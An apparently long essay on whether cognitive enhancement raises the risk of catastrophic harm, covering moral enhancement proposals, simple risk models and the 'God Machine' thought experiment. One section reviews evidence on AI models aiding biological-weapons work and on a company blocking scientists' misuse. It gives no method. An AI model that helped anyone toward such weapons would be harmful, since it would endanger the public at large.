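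In a later paper, they went further and speculated that technological development became worse all things considered about half a century ago, when it first provided the means of causing Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They do not make this claim about all technological development since the Stone Age, and they do not recommend a halt, because research into moral enhancement also needs science. Still, *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by Gordon and Ragonese, restates the argument as giving at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement while safe moral enhancement is a long way off.

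### Why amplification alone is not enough

The stronger claim, that progress is worse all things considered, doesn't follow from amplification alone. If enhancement increases good and harm in the same proportion, a society that already does more good than harm ends up better off. Suppose the people in a society do 100 units of good and 60 units of harm a year. If enhancement doubles both, the balance rises from +40 to +80, although the victims also suffer twice as much. To show that the society ends up worse off, Persson and Savulescu need to show that harm grows faster than good, that some new kind of harm becomes possible at a certain level of ability, or that some of the harm can't be undone.

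If good doubles while harm quadruples, the society does 200 units of good and 240 of harm, and the balance falls to −40. The harm asymmetry does not guarantee a result like this, and it may even point the other way. If harming people is already easy, extra ability adds little to it. The driver who wants to plough into a crowd does not need a better memory. Developing a vaccine is hard, so extra ability could help the researcher much more. The asymmetry describes the situation at a given level of ability, but the argument depends on what happens when ability rises.

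That claim is most plausible for harms that are still too difficult for nearly everyone. Hardly anybody can build a weapon that would kill millions, but a modest rise in average ability could greatly increase the number who can. If building one takes ability four standard deviations above average, and ability follows a bell curve, about 3 people in 100,000 reach that level, or some 250,000 out of eight billion. If enhancement raised everyone by half a standard deviation, about 1.9 million would reach it, more than seven times as many. Current drugs probably have no such effect, since healthy people on methylphenidate did worse at the knapsack problems.

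There would also be seven times as many people able to do equally difficult good things, such as developing vaccines. This would not cancel out the added danger, because the vaccine researchers would partly duplicate each other's work, while each additional person able to build the weapon might decide to use it.

Irreversible harm can also lower the total benefit by shortening the society's life. The society with a balance of +80 a year is better off overall than it was at +40 only if it lasts more than half as long. Suppose it already faces a 1% chance of destruction each year from other causes, and so can expect to last about 100 years. An extra yearly risk of 0.1% cuts that to about 91 years, so the society still gains from doubling its balance. But if the original risk was only 0.01% a year, the society could expect to last 10,000 years, and the same extra risk cuts this to about 909,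 which leaves it worse off.

The safer a society is from other dangers, the more it stands to lose from a new way of destroying itself. Harris's list of other dangers, which includes asteroids, new diseases and climate change, therefore supports faster science in two ways. Science may reduce those dangers, and while they remain large, the extra risk from science shortens society's expected future by less. Persson and Savulescu's stronger claim holds only if the expected future is long or the rise in risk is much larger than 0.1% a year.

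### How the risk depends on the number of capable people

If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table shows the result when *p* is one in a million. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true value of *p*.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Share of attempts blocked | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
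|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | 63% |

With a million capable people, we would expect one attempt a year on average. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year is 63% and not 100% because some years would have several attempts and others none. The people in the second row are no worse than those in the first. The danger grows only because more people have the means, as Persson and Savulescu predict.

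The third row shows how better defence could answer their argument. Blocking 99.9% of attempts has the same effect as making everyone a thousand times less likely to try. Harris suggests a similar defence when he writes that cognitive enhancement might help scientists produce a vaccine against an engineered virus in time.

Defence on this scale would have to last, though. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over a century and about 50% over seven centuries. The defence would also have to keep improving as the number of capable people grew, as the last row shows. And the table's figures hold only if each attempt has a separate chance of getting through. If one attacker found a gap and described it online, the next hundred could use it too.

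Sotos uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts. The median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*Np*) years. He put today's *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because only they could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise *N*, he searched a database of medical research and found almost 180,000 people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the one-in-a-million figure to these people and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. If making a weapon also requires staff and expensive equipment, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could do it, the median rises to 251 years.

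The figure of 3.8 years is hard to believe. If 180,000 people had each had that chance every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026. Its survival isn't conclusive evidence, because survivors can only observe that they survived, but it suggests that most of these scientists can't end civilisation or are much less likely to try than assumed. Sotos himself says that the number actually engineering artificial organisms was "certainly far smaller".

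He also assumes that everyone has the same *p*, and says that letting it vary around the same average would make survival less likely. That is true if *p* differs from person to person, but uncertainty about the average itself makes survival more likely. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be two in a million for everyone or zero for everyone. The expected value of *p* is still one in a million, but the chance that a million capable people cause a catastrophe in the first year is 43% instead of 63%.

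Another assumption is that the first successful attack causes Ultimate Harm. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills half the population. Extinction, which Cooper defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, took 8,000 years on average. The population would presumably collapse early on and last so long only because few people remained to release anything. But the model shows that a terrible catastrophe need not be Ultimate Harm.

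Sotos is pessimistic about defence. Each new disease may need its own remedy, and someone has to detect the attack, identify the cause, and make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. Officials also have to decide to act soon enough. He concludes that work on defences should proceed alongside work on any new treatment that an attacker could adapt.

### Whether cognitive help puts mass harm within more people's reach

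These calculations show what would follow if *N* rose, and the second of the five points is that cognitive enhancement would help raise it. Nobody has tested whether a focus drug would do this. The closest evidence comes from AI models, which supply knowledge and planning from outside a person's head.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from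 0.74 to 2.62.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice partly explains this result. The mid-2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Some people took the result to mean that the need for hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text, keeps novices from doing serious harm. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

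Assessments of later models are more worrying than the trial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts whose talent limits the development of new weapons, though it was somewhat uncertain about this. Anthropic had said that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

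Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not cross the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that this kind of test would warn of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, reviewing the Mythos 5.1 assessment, observes that it depends mostly on the model's failures of judgement and guidance in exercises with human testers. The assessment is therefore sensitive to who the testers are and how well they use the model.

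On this evidence, Persson and Savulescu's second point looks right for known weapons, at least for people with some training, but it is less clear for the weapons their argument most depends on. Known weapons can kill a great many people, but a weapon capable of Ultimate Harm would probably have to be new, or at least much worse than anything laboratories now hold. Scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people the company blocked were scientists, whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". Such people already have the laboratory skills, so the trial did not measure the kind of help they would need from a model.

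An AI model also differs from a drug in that its maker can limit what it helps people do. A company that sells a focus pill can decide who gets it, but can't stop it from working when a customer starts planning an attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

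## Whether enhancing moral capacities avoids the danger

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is to enhance people morally as well as cognitively. Someone would then have to decide which motives count as better. A less intrusive plan would be capacity-only reshaping, changing what people can do, notice or think through without choosing their values or moral conclusions for them. A focus pill changes only capacities, and it makes the contented fraudster better at fraud. But other capacities might favour good aims. For example, he might find his work harder if he could vividly imagine how a client feels on losing her savings.

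### Direct and indirect moral enhancement

*Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer, 2015) calls a moral enhancement direct if the enhancer designs it to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right. An indirect enhancement is meant to help people reach correct moral conclusions more often, without the enhancer specifying those conclusions. A drug designed to make people more generous is direct, and a course in logic is usually indirect.

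Schaefer objects to direct enhancement of whole populations, even when a government only subsidises it. His main argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Enhancers make moral mistakes, and a programme that makes everyone share their views also removes the dissenters who could have corrected them. Mill's example was Marcus Aurelius, a wise Roman emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society needed a common doctrine. Schaefer also thinks people lose something when another person's will replaces their own. If Alex punches Ben because she dislikes him, she is responsible, but not if Carlos made her do it with a mind-control device.

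Persson and Savulescu chose altruism and justice partly because hardly anyone opposes them. Schaefer replies that the agreement ends once the enhancer has to decide how much altruism morality demands, or what justice consists in. They could answer that a morally stagnant society is better than no society. Schaefer responds that a society unable to correct its morals may later face a different catastrophe. But he concedes that his objections may not be decisive if humanity's survival depends on direct enhancement, which is roughly what Persson and Savulescu believe.

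Schaefer would rather improve people's reasoning and reduce *akrasia*, or weakness of will. He accepts that stronger willpower would have led Huck Finn to turn Jim in, but he thinks the case is striking because it is unusual. People's considered judgements usually take more into account than their impulses do, so helping people act on those judgements should improve their conduct more often than it worsens it.

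That may well be true, but it only concerns the number of cases, not how much good or harm each one does. Suppose better self-control leads 99 people to do one more unit of good each, and helps one person finish a plan that does 1,000 units of harm. It would then have improved the conduct of 99% of people and still left the world 901 units worse off.

### Six capacities and three difficult people

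Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, give a fuller list of capacities to improve. They start from an early paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to identify competent moral judges by their characteristics and not by the conclusions they reach. The list has six items:

- **Logical competence** is the ability to draw valid inferences and spot contradictions. Someone who thinks that every corrupt politician deserves punishment, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he does not deserve punishment has to give up one of these views.
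- **Conceptual understanding** is a clear grasp of what a moral idea means, what it applies to and how much it weighs against others.
- **Empirical competence** is knowledge and memory of relevant facts, such as whether a senator really took a bribe.
- **Openness to revision** is willingness to change one's views after careful reflection.
- **Empathetic understanding** is the ability to imagine what another person is going through.
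- **Bias avoidance** means keeping morally irrelevant factors out of moral judgements.

Schaefer and Savulescu claim only that improving these capacities generally makes people's moral judgements more reliable. Someone who has all six may still judge badly.

Three people are hard cases for the idea that enhancing moral capacities avoids the danger. The sadist wants others to suffer. The fanatic believes he has a duty to kill members of a rival sect and would give his life to do it. The selfish planner is like the fraudster, except that he cares about nobody but himself, not even family. The table shows how enhancing each capacity would probably affect them.

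| Capacity | Sadist | Fanatic | Selfish planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Makes more coherent plans | Finds a flaw in his creed, or applies it more strictly | Tells more consistent lies |
| Conceptual understanding | Changes little | May ask who counts as an enemy | Changes little |
| Empirical competence | Learns how to avoid capture | May drop false beliefs about the sect | Sees the risks to himself |
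| Openness to revision | Changes little unless he has doubts | May reconsider the duty itself | Drops methods that fail |
| Empathetic understanding | Learns what hurts most | May pity his victims | Reads his clients better |
| Bias avoidance | Depends on what counts as bias | Depends on what counts as bias | Depends on what counts as bias |

Enhancing moral capacities is most likely to help the fanatic, because he wants to do what is right and is wrong about what that is. The sadist and the planner needn't be wrong about anything, and either might agree that what he does is immoral and carry on. Schaefer and Savulescu are mostly concerned with judges, jurors and ethics committees, whose job is to judge correctly, and they leave *akrasia*, or weakness of will, off their list because it concerns action rather than judgement. A sadist who is ashamed of his cruelty would need self-control as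 well as good judgement to stop, but a sadist who isn't ashamed would use that self-control to plan.

The capacities that help most are also the least neutral. Openness is partly a motive, as Schaefer and Savulescu say, so a drug that made the fanatic more open would change what he wants. Bias avoidance depends on a view about which factors are morally relevant. An enhancer who treats race as irrelevant, whatever anyone thinks, has taken a moral position, although a fairly safe one. Schaefer and Savulescu offer a more neutral definition, on which people are biased only if they take account of something they consider irrelevant. They admit that a thoroughgoing racist would then not be biased. The fanatic would not be biased either, because he thinks a person's sect matters a great deal.

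They choose the neutral option for empathy, leaving out sympathy because promoting it would presuppose that people ought to relieve suffering. They argue that someone who can imagine torture will give its badness proper weight against goods such as preventing terrorism. But that badness is what attracts a sadist, and the capacity he lacks is sympathy.

### Good procedures and bad starting points

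The obvious objection, which Schaefer and Savulescu call "garbage in, garbage out," is that better procedures may only lead people with bad starting points to worse conclusions. Huck Finn might have reasoned his way to turning Jim in, and dismissed their friendship as a bias. They reply that other capacities would improve along with logic. Better knowledge would undermine the racist claims behind slavery, and empathy would make Huck take Jim's suffering fully into account.

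They also defend consistency on its own. Someone who holds contradictory views is certainly wrong about at least one of them. If people are as likely to drop the false view as the true one, removing the contradiction at least gives them a chance of being right.

Removing contradictions helps less with conduct than with belief. Suppose 100 men each hold a humane principle and a cruel one that contradict each other, and each man acts on one or the other at random. Half of their acts are cruel. They then notice the contradiction, and 50 keep the humane principle while 50 keep the cruel one. Half of their acts are still cruel, but the same 50 men now commit all of them. If a massacre takes ten cruel decisions in a row, each man previously had about a 0.1% chance of making all ten. Now 50 of them would. The other 50 would just as reliably complete a good project that takes ten humane decisions,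 so the value of consistency depends on whether long good projects outweigh long bad ones.

Schaefer and Savulescu see no reason why people would systematically drop the *better* of two conflicting views. One possible reason is that the better view often requires people to give up more. A fraudster who notices that he condemns theft but makes his living from it can give up either the condemnation or the income. If he keeps the income, Schaefer and Savulescu could say that his choice reflects a self-interested bias, which bias avoidance would correct. But on their neutral definition, bias avoidance would correct it only if he already thought his own interests should not decide the matter.

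### Capacities that regulate other traits

More empathy is not always better, even in decent people. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, point out that grief counsellors can become so exhausted by their clients' pain that they do their jobs worse. Empathy also favours victims whom people can picture. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that many Americans would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would donate on hearing that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts would decline and slightly more people would die.

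Earp and colleagues compare empathy to hearing. Someone with very sensitive ears would be miserable in a noisy street unless she could also tune sounds out. They therefore distinguish first-order capacities, such as empathy and a sense of fairness, from second-order capacities that regulate them. A person with second-order control over empathy can tell when it is morally desirable to feel it or act on it, and can feel or suppress it accordingly. A surgeon with this control could set her empathy aside during an operation and recover it when she talks to the patient's family.

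A torturer could also use the ability to turn empathy up and down, raising it to choose a method and lowering it to carry the method out. Earp and colleagues can reply that he lacks the other part of the capacity, because he misjudges when empathy is desirable. That is true, but the definition then contains a moral standard, as the social definition of self-control did, and somebody has to apply it. A drug might strengthen only the ability to turn empathy up and down, which is the part the torturer can use. Earp and colleagues accept that there are exceptions, and say of Himmler that, given his firm and false moral beliefs, "the weaker his will, the better".

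Earp and colleagues imagine a pill that makes the moral lessons of Tolstoy more compelling to someone who is reading him. They would want people to take it voluntarily, alongside ordinary moral education and with time to reflect. The choice of book would be very important, because a sect could hand out the same pill with its own scriptures. Earp and colleagues also mention societies that give young people hallucinogens in coming-of-age rituals, to heighten moral learning and create a bond among group members. Whether outsiders gain from that bond depends on what the group teaches.

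### Changing motives

Enhancing capacities alone can leave the sadist as he was, so some philosophers would change motives. Douglas's proposal is the least intrusive. He would weaken counter-moral emotions, which interfere with moral reasoning, sympathy and any other plausibly good motive. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas 2011) describes James, a judge with a racist upbringing who knows that his emotional reactions still lead him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. He could take a drug that reduces this bias.

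James already rejects the bias, so the drug helps him act on values he holds. Even Schaefer would allow this, since he doesn't object to letting people directly enhance themselves. But if use is voluntary, the drug will mainly attract people like James. The sadist enjoys his impulses, so he has no reason to take a drug to curb them. The fanatic might take the drug gladly and use it on the wrong emotion. Douglas raises this problem himself, noting that Himmler would have regarded losing sympathy for Jews as a moral improvement.

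For the selfish planner, the difficulty is getting the dose right. Harris had objected that the traits behind wickedness are also necessary for a moral life, and Douglas partly agrees. Too much love of oneself or one's family crowds out concern for others, but some is good. Douglas compares imprecise drugs for altering emotions to imprecise psychiatric drugs, which doctors use cautiously and try to improve. The history of brain stimulation gives reason for concern. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, hoped such techniques would make people happier and less cruel. Within months, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots.

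Persson and Savulescu's proposal would reach more people, because they want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice in everyone. If it worked, it would give the sadist and the planner what they lack. The fanatic is a harder case because he may already be very altruistic towards his own people, and Persson and Savulescu rely on the sense of justice to correct that kind of partiality. *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* interprets this sense of justice as a desire to do what one *thinks* is just. The fanatic thinks the killings are just, so strengthening that desire would make him more determined. An enhancer could instead give him the desire to do what really is just, but would then have to decide what is just.

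Ahlskog proposes lowering self-interest before raising cognitive capacity. He thinks a weaker sense of self may make people less self-interested. He cites experiments in which people behaved more generously after seeing awe-inspiring scenery, and others in which people who had practised mindfulness meditation were more likely to give up a chair to someone in need. He also mentions volunteers who reported being more altruistic fourteen months after taking psilocybin, the active ingredient of some hallucinogenic mushrooms. He admits that the effect of meditation may have other causes.

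In Ahlskog's model, weakening self-interest doesn't change the behavior of someone who cares only about himself. If the planner gives himself a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of zero, he still spends everything on himself after a drug cuts the 10 to 5. Ahlskog leaves such people out of his argument.

Ahlskog doesn't discuss the fanatic, whom his remedy could make worse. Suppose a fanatic gives a weight of 6 to himself, 2 to his family and 2 to his cause, and divides 100 units of effort in proportion. The cause gets 20 units. If a drug halves his self-interest, the cause gets about 29. If another drug then raises his total effort by half, it gets about 43. The fanatic is not a psychopath, and his devotion to the cause may look like the concern for a wide group that Ahlskog wants to release. Self-interest, like weakness of will, sometimes protects other people, as when fear of death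 stops someone from carrying out a suicide bombing.

None of these drugs exists in the form the proposals require. Specker and colleagues concluded from their review that many writers overestimate what is feasible. They would rather the debate were about treating particular moral pathologies than about enhancing all of humanity.

### Oxytocin and loyalty to one's own group

For a time, oxytocin seemed the closest thing to a drug for kindness. In *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, a doctoral thesis that Savulescu supervised, Fabiano (2018) warns that a drug that made individuals cooperate more could also make them more parochial, and so lead to conflict between groups.

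Some experiments support a mild form of the worry. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* describes three by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, in which people inhaled oxytocin or a placebo, then played games between groups. Those on oxytocin trusted and favoured their own group more, but showed no more hatred or distrust of the other group. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a review, reaches a similar conclusion. For example, Dutch participants who took oxytocin said they liked other Dutch people more.

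Outsiders can end up worse off even if nobody dislikes them more. In Ahlskog's model, this happens to strangers when a man comes to care more about his family.

Other results contradict the pattern. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for the pain of people in another group, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they were not competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* states its main finding in its title, and that finding concerns the body's own oxytocin.

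Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, call the findings on oxytocin and relations between groups inconsistent. They gave 204 Israeli students oxytocin or a placebo and had pairs compete for a bonus, which went to the pair with more players willing to give up their own money. Men whose testosterone rose during the session were more willing to give up money, but oxytocin greatly weakened this link. In women, the effects of oxytocin did not depend on testosterone. The researchers did not preregister the study, and 204 people were too few to detect small interactions reliably.

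Oxytocin's effect on trust has also replicated poorly. In one test of trust, participants put their answers to confidential questions in an envelope, and researchers record how securely they close it. An early study using this test reported one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, could not replicate that result in two attempts. Their findings rule out a large effect but not a small one.

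So it is uncertain whether inhaled oxytocin does much at all, and the claim that it makes people parochial is about as uncertain as the claim that it makes them kind. The case against boosting empathy doesn't depend on oxytocin. Ahlskog cites a finding that MDMA (ecstasy) increased empathy towards friends but not strangers, and Schelling's hospital example supports the case without involving a drug.

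### The designer's dilemma

Better knowledge might remove many of these practical problems. Imagine a designer who is far more capable than any human and wishes everyone well. She can raise any capacity in everyone overnight and knows exactly what will follow, but she has promised not to choose anyone's values.

Someone who promises to enhance people's capacities without influencing their values apparently cannot keep that promise and also remove the danger. Enhancing a capacity that serves all aims equally, such as planning, helps the sadist, the fanatic and the selfish planner along with everyone else. Enhancing a capacity that reliably leads people to good aims would influence their values.

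Schaefer considers a human version of this problem, in which an enhancer improves people's reasoning because he expects it to make them more altruistic. Schaefer counts this as direct enhancement. For it to be indirect, the enhancer would have to choose ways of reasoning on their own merits and accept whatever conclusions people reached. He could judge his success only by whether the capacities worked, because judging whether people had become better would mean measuring them against his own moral views.

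This is easier for human enhancers because they know less about the results. A teacher who sets up a logic course doesn't know what her pupils will end up thinking about war or eating meat, but the designer does. Suppose one package of capacities would lead 60% of people to oppose a certain war and another would lead 80% to oppose it. The designer knows these figures before she chooses, and she also knows how many people would oppose the war if she did nothing.

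But foreseeing a result is different from choosing something because of it. An arithmetic teacher knows that her pupils will conclude that 12 × 12 is 144, and nobody thinks she has imposed her opinion on them. Similarly, the designer could pick the package that most improves people's accuracy on questions with checkable answers, such as what another person is feeling, and ignore its effect on their views on war.

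A benevolent designer would find the rule hard to follow. If the most accurate package also produced the most mass murderers, she would have to choose it anyway or start selecting by results. She might make an exception to prevent results as bad as Ultimate Harm. Most people would be grateful, but she would have chosen at least one value for everyone, including the fanatic, who might not share it.

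She could also publish what each package does and let people choose. James would choose the one that reduced his bias. This respects everyone's values, including the values that make some people dangerous.

### Reasoning and installed conclusions

A defender of capacity-only reshaping could say that influencing people's values is harmless if it happens through their own reasoning. One example is the fraudster who assumed that insurance would cover his clients' losses. If the designer improves his ability to check facts, he finds that there is no insurance and stops. If she instead implants an aversion to fraud, he stops at once. Had the insurance existed, he would have carried on after the first change but still stopped after the second. With the first change, his decision depends on his reasons, and he can explain it and revise it later.

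Schaefer relies on the difference between improving people's reasoning and instilling particular values in them. He admits that improving reasoning still imposes ideas about which ways of thinking are reliable, and that some people reject those ideas, such as philosophers who believe in true contradictions. But he thinks this threatens individuality no more than teaching history or science does. People who reason better may reject the enhancer's values, which could not happen if the enhancer had instilled those values directly.

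Reasoning is an imperfect dividing line, though. The judge's drug acts on his emotions, not his reasoning, yet it makes his sentences depend more on the evidence. Persson and Savulescu can defend some of their proposals in the same way. They expect morally enhanced people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and they argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. A man with more sympathy still has to find out who is suffering and what would help.

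Influence that passes through a person's reasoning can also be manipulative. The designer might know that a juror gives most weight to whatever he thinks of first. By choosing which true facts come to his mind, and in what order, she could lead him to acquit or convict as she liked. He would consider every fact himself and never notice her influence. To rule this out, we also need to ask whether she would have given him the same help if it had led him to the opposite verdict. The arithmetic teacher passes that test, since she would teach multiplication the same way whatever 12 × 12 turned out to be.

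If both conditions hold, enhancing moral capacities partly avoids the danger. The designer can influence people's values without choosing them, so enhancing a capacity that tends to produce good aims need not break her promise. But she still can't guarantee that everyone will be safe, because the sadist could learn the same facts as the fraudster, reason about them equally well and continue anyway.

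The number of people like the sadist matters because the designer has made everyone more capable. In the earlier bell-curve example, about seven times as many people became able to build a weapon that could kill millions. To keep the danger from rising, better reasoning would have to dissuade about 86% of those who would otherwise use one, and the rest would be people whom reasons could not persuade. The experiments on cooperation and numeracy show no sign of an effect that large on what people want.

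If Michael Smith is right that fully rational people would all come to want the same things, and those things are good, the designer could escape the dilemma by making everyone fully rational. Their own reasoning would then lead them to want good things. If Hume is right, a few coherent Caligulas would remain however well everyone reasoned. Even on Smith's view, people who are only somewhat more rational may be worse than before. Korsgaard's lawyer, for example, had reflected enough to lose a scruple but not enough to find a better reason for keeping it.

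## Delaying enhancement or blocking catastrophic acts

Governments could leave the sadist's values alone and try to limit the damage he does. They could delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement exists, so that people like him don't become more capable in the meantime. Or they could let everyone become more capable and stop only the worst acts.

### Waiting for moral enhancement

Delaying cognitive enhancement seems attractive if faster science puts mass killing within more people's reach. But Fenton points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral bioenhancement also depends on scientific progress, as Persson and Savulescu accept. Cognitively enhanced scientists would probably make that progress sooner, so a ban on enhancing them would prolong the wait for moral bioenhancement.

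Whether waiting is safer depends on how much cognitive enhancement speeds up research on moral enhancement and how much it raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the research would take 100 years at the present pace, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until then. The total risk is about 10%. If cognitive enhancement doubled the pace, the research would take only 50 years, and the total risk would be lower as long as the yearly risk less than doubled. Fenton adds that people already face enough danger to make moral enhancement urgent. Existing dangers support her case because better memories among scientists would hardly change the risk from nuclear weapons that already exist, though the risk from engineered viruses could easily more than double.

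Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue science. In 2008 they said scientific progress was like a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. She replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone with a serious disease or failing crops could gain a great deal. Forgoing progress may not be safe either, since climate change also threatens human survival and cognitive enhancement might help solve it. But she goes too far in saying that people will almost certainly not find a solution without enhancement. Part of the difficulty is getting people to adopt the solutions they already have, as she partly admits when she hopes for economists who can persuade politicians to support alternative energy.

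Harris objects that during the delay, people would die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. He also doubts that anyone would know when to end the delay. Researchers would first have to perfect moral enhancement, governments would have to get it to everyone, and then everyone would have to wait to see whether anybody still attempted mass destruction. If such attempts happen once in fifty years, twenty years without one would show little about whether the enhancement had worked.

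Persson and Savulescu deny that they recommend halting cognitive enhancement, which they say would "hardly be coherent" when moral enhancement may depend on faster science. They would rather pursue both kinds of enhancement and direct some of the faster research towards moral bioenhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives up the protection that a delay would offer. If a tenth of enhanced scientists work on altruism, the other nine-tenths can still make discoveries that a killer could use.

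Delaying enhancement would slow the growth in the number of people able to cause great harm, but it would not make that harm harder to cause, so it would only postpone the danger. It would also require every country with the relevant drugs to hold them back, and each would have to trust the others not to give them secretly to weapons scientists.

### Enhancing a few scientists first

Gordon and Ragonese propose a way out of what they call a "spinning wheel of delays". In the first stage, regulators would give new cognitive enhancers only to researchers working on moral enhancement. The second stage would begin once those researchers had found a safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone could then take it, and governments would encourage but not force people to do so, because compulsory treatment violates bodily autonomy. Only people who had taken it could have the cognitive enhancers.

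Some of the researchers in the first stage might be corrupt. Gordon and Ragonese reply that they are not concerned with ordinary corruption, such as using a sharper mind to make money dishonestly. They argue that a small group is very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. If one person in a million wants this, a random group of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. They would also screen candidates psychologically. But the group would not be random, because someone who wanted to destroy humanity would have a reason to apply. A scientific career is not much reassurance either, since the people Anthropic blocked over possible biological weapons work were scientists.

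Gordon and Ragonese give reasonable replies to two objections. The first is that the enhancers might leak to the public. They accept this, but think the risk is worth taking because the world is already in danger without moral enhancement. The second is that science is done by teams rather than brilliant individuals. They answer that better memory and focus help people work together and check one another's results.

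A more serious difficulty is that the proposal controls who takes the drugs but not who uses the discoveries of people who take them. A killer who refused both drugs could still read an enhanced virologist's paper. The proposal would protect people from him only if he needed the enhancer himself, or if journals and laboratories kept dangerous results secret.

Whether requiring moral enhancement before other enhancements works also depends on what it does to each person. If a stronger sense of justice made a fanatic more determined, he would still qualify for a focus pill. Other people might not have a very free choice, because if enhanced candidates get most of the good jobs, anyone who refuses the moral drug is at a disadvantage at work. Gordon and Ragonese count this incentive to take the drug as a benefit.

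The vaccine researcher in the opening example would have to wait until the second stage for her pill, because she does not work on moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese concede that anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously must accept some such losses. Compared with general access, their plan reduces the danger from enhanced people, but it leaves harm as easy to cause as before. People would have to trust the regulators who hand out the drugs, the psychologists who screen the researchers, and whoever decides that a moral enhancement works.

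### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson described a way to stop the worst acts in a 2012 thought experiment. Vagena (2018) translated it into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In their story, scientists can modify human embryos by 2050 so that each nerve cell transmits data about its activity and responds to outside signals. A worldwide network sends the data to a computer called the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

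The machine ignores small lies and infidelities. It acts only when someone is about to do something gravely harmful or unjust. If a man intends to murder an innocent person and is certain to go through with it, the machine makes him change his mind. It rarely has to, because most people in the story have also had moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu later explained that they regard the machine's interference as bad in itself, and justified only when it prevents something worse, such as murder, torture or rape. The machine would not stop petty theft or tax evasion. They do not call it a moral enhancement, because it does not improve anyone's motives.

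The machine could stop people whom better reasoning would not dissuade. The sadist could still want others to suffer and the fanatic could still believe he had a duty to kill, but neither could act on it. It is less clear whether the machine would stop the fraudster. Stealing the savings of hundreds of clients is much worse than petty theft, but no single client loses as much as a murder victim does.

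While it worked, the machine would remove the harm asymmetry for deliberate killing, because a driver could no longer decide to plough into a crowd but could still donate to an aid agency. Persson and Savulescu say we may also imagine the machine preventing unintentional harm, but it would have to understand laboratories as well as minds to stop a careless technician from releasing a virus. It would also miss damage that builds up from many small acts, as when each fisherman on a lake takes slightly too many fish.

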